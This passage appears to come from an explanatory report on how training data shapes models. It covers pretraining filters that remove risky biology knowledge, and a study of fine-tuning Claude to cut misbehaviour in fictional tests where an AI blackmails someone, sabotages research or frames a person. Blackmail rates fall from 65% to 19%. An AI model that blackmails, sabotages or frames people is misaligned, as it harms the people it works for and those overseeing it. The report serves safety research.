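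The researchers tested the models with four-option questions about risky biology. In one version of the test, the model saw all four options together, and in the other it rated each answer separately. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

| Filter | Risky biology, all options shown | Risky biology, answers rated separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
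| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models knew much less about the risky topics and did about as well on everything else. Several filters gave similar results, so training randomness is an unlikely explanation. However, this comparison doesn't establish whether filtering also changed how much models vary between runs.

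The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of risky biology text. By contrast, a method that suppressed the knowledge after pretraining quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. Recovery tests like these can distinguish removal from suppression.

The experiment measured the effect of removing everything the filter caught, including a lot of harmless text. In one test collection, only 44% of the documents flagged by the word list were about the risky topics. Filtering also didn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

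The result may not apply to harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can develop a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests without any such knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but subliminal learning is another reason to doubt that removing visibly harmful text will remove every harmful tendency.

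Each full training run took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. The main stage used about 410 million documents. Retraining once without each document would take those 128 chips more than five million years. Testing a few large classes of documents is feasible at this scale, but larger models take far more compute, so an auditor may have to test classes on a smaller model or change only a later stage of training.

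### Comparing kinds of training data

Anthropic compared classes of data in later stages of training, where each test needs less computation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to reduce misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas:

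| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those replies | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

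The AI itself faces the dilemma in the first three kinds of added data, as it does in the test, but in the advice data a user faces it. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data. An auditor who checked each conversation for resemblance to the test would have expected the test-like data to have more effect per token.

The choice of measurement also mattered. Training directly on test-like dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the test, but without a matching improvement in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best score for overall misbehaviour in that audit. If Kutasov and colleagues had used only the original test, the larger test-like dataset would have looked as good as the advice.

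They also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, they started reinforcement learning from four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. The benefits of that earlier training lasted. Each version produced its own replies during reinforcement learning, so the comparison included changes in later data that replay would have left out.

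These experiments show what happens when a developer adds a class of data, but they don't identify which original data caused the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that gaps in safety training let Claude fall back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The success of the new stories fits that explanation, but they could have worked for other reasons. To test the role of science fiction directly, someone would have to pretrain a model without it. The researchers also worked mostly with two sizes of Claude model, and their tests cover only some of the ways a model could cause harm.

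It is also uncertain which feature of the successful data mattered. Kutasov and colleagues credit the visible ethical reasoning. To get it, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the replies, then removed those instructions before training. In subliminal learning experiments, an instructed model similarly generates data for a copy of itself, so some of the benefit might have come through patterns a reader wouldn't notice. Training an unrelated model on the same replies would help test this, because subliminal effects should mostly disappear while lessons from the visible reasoning should remain.
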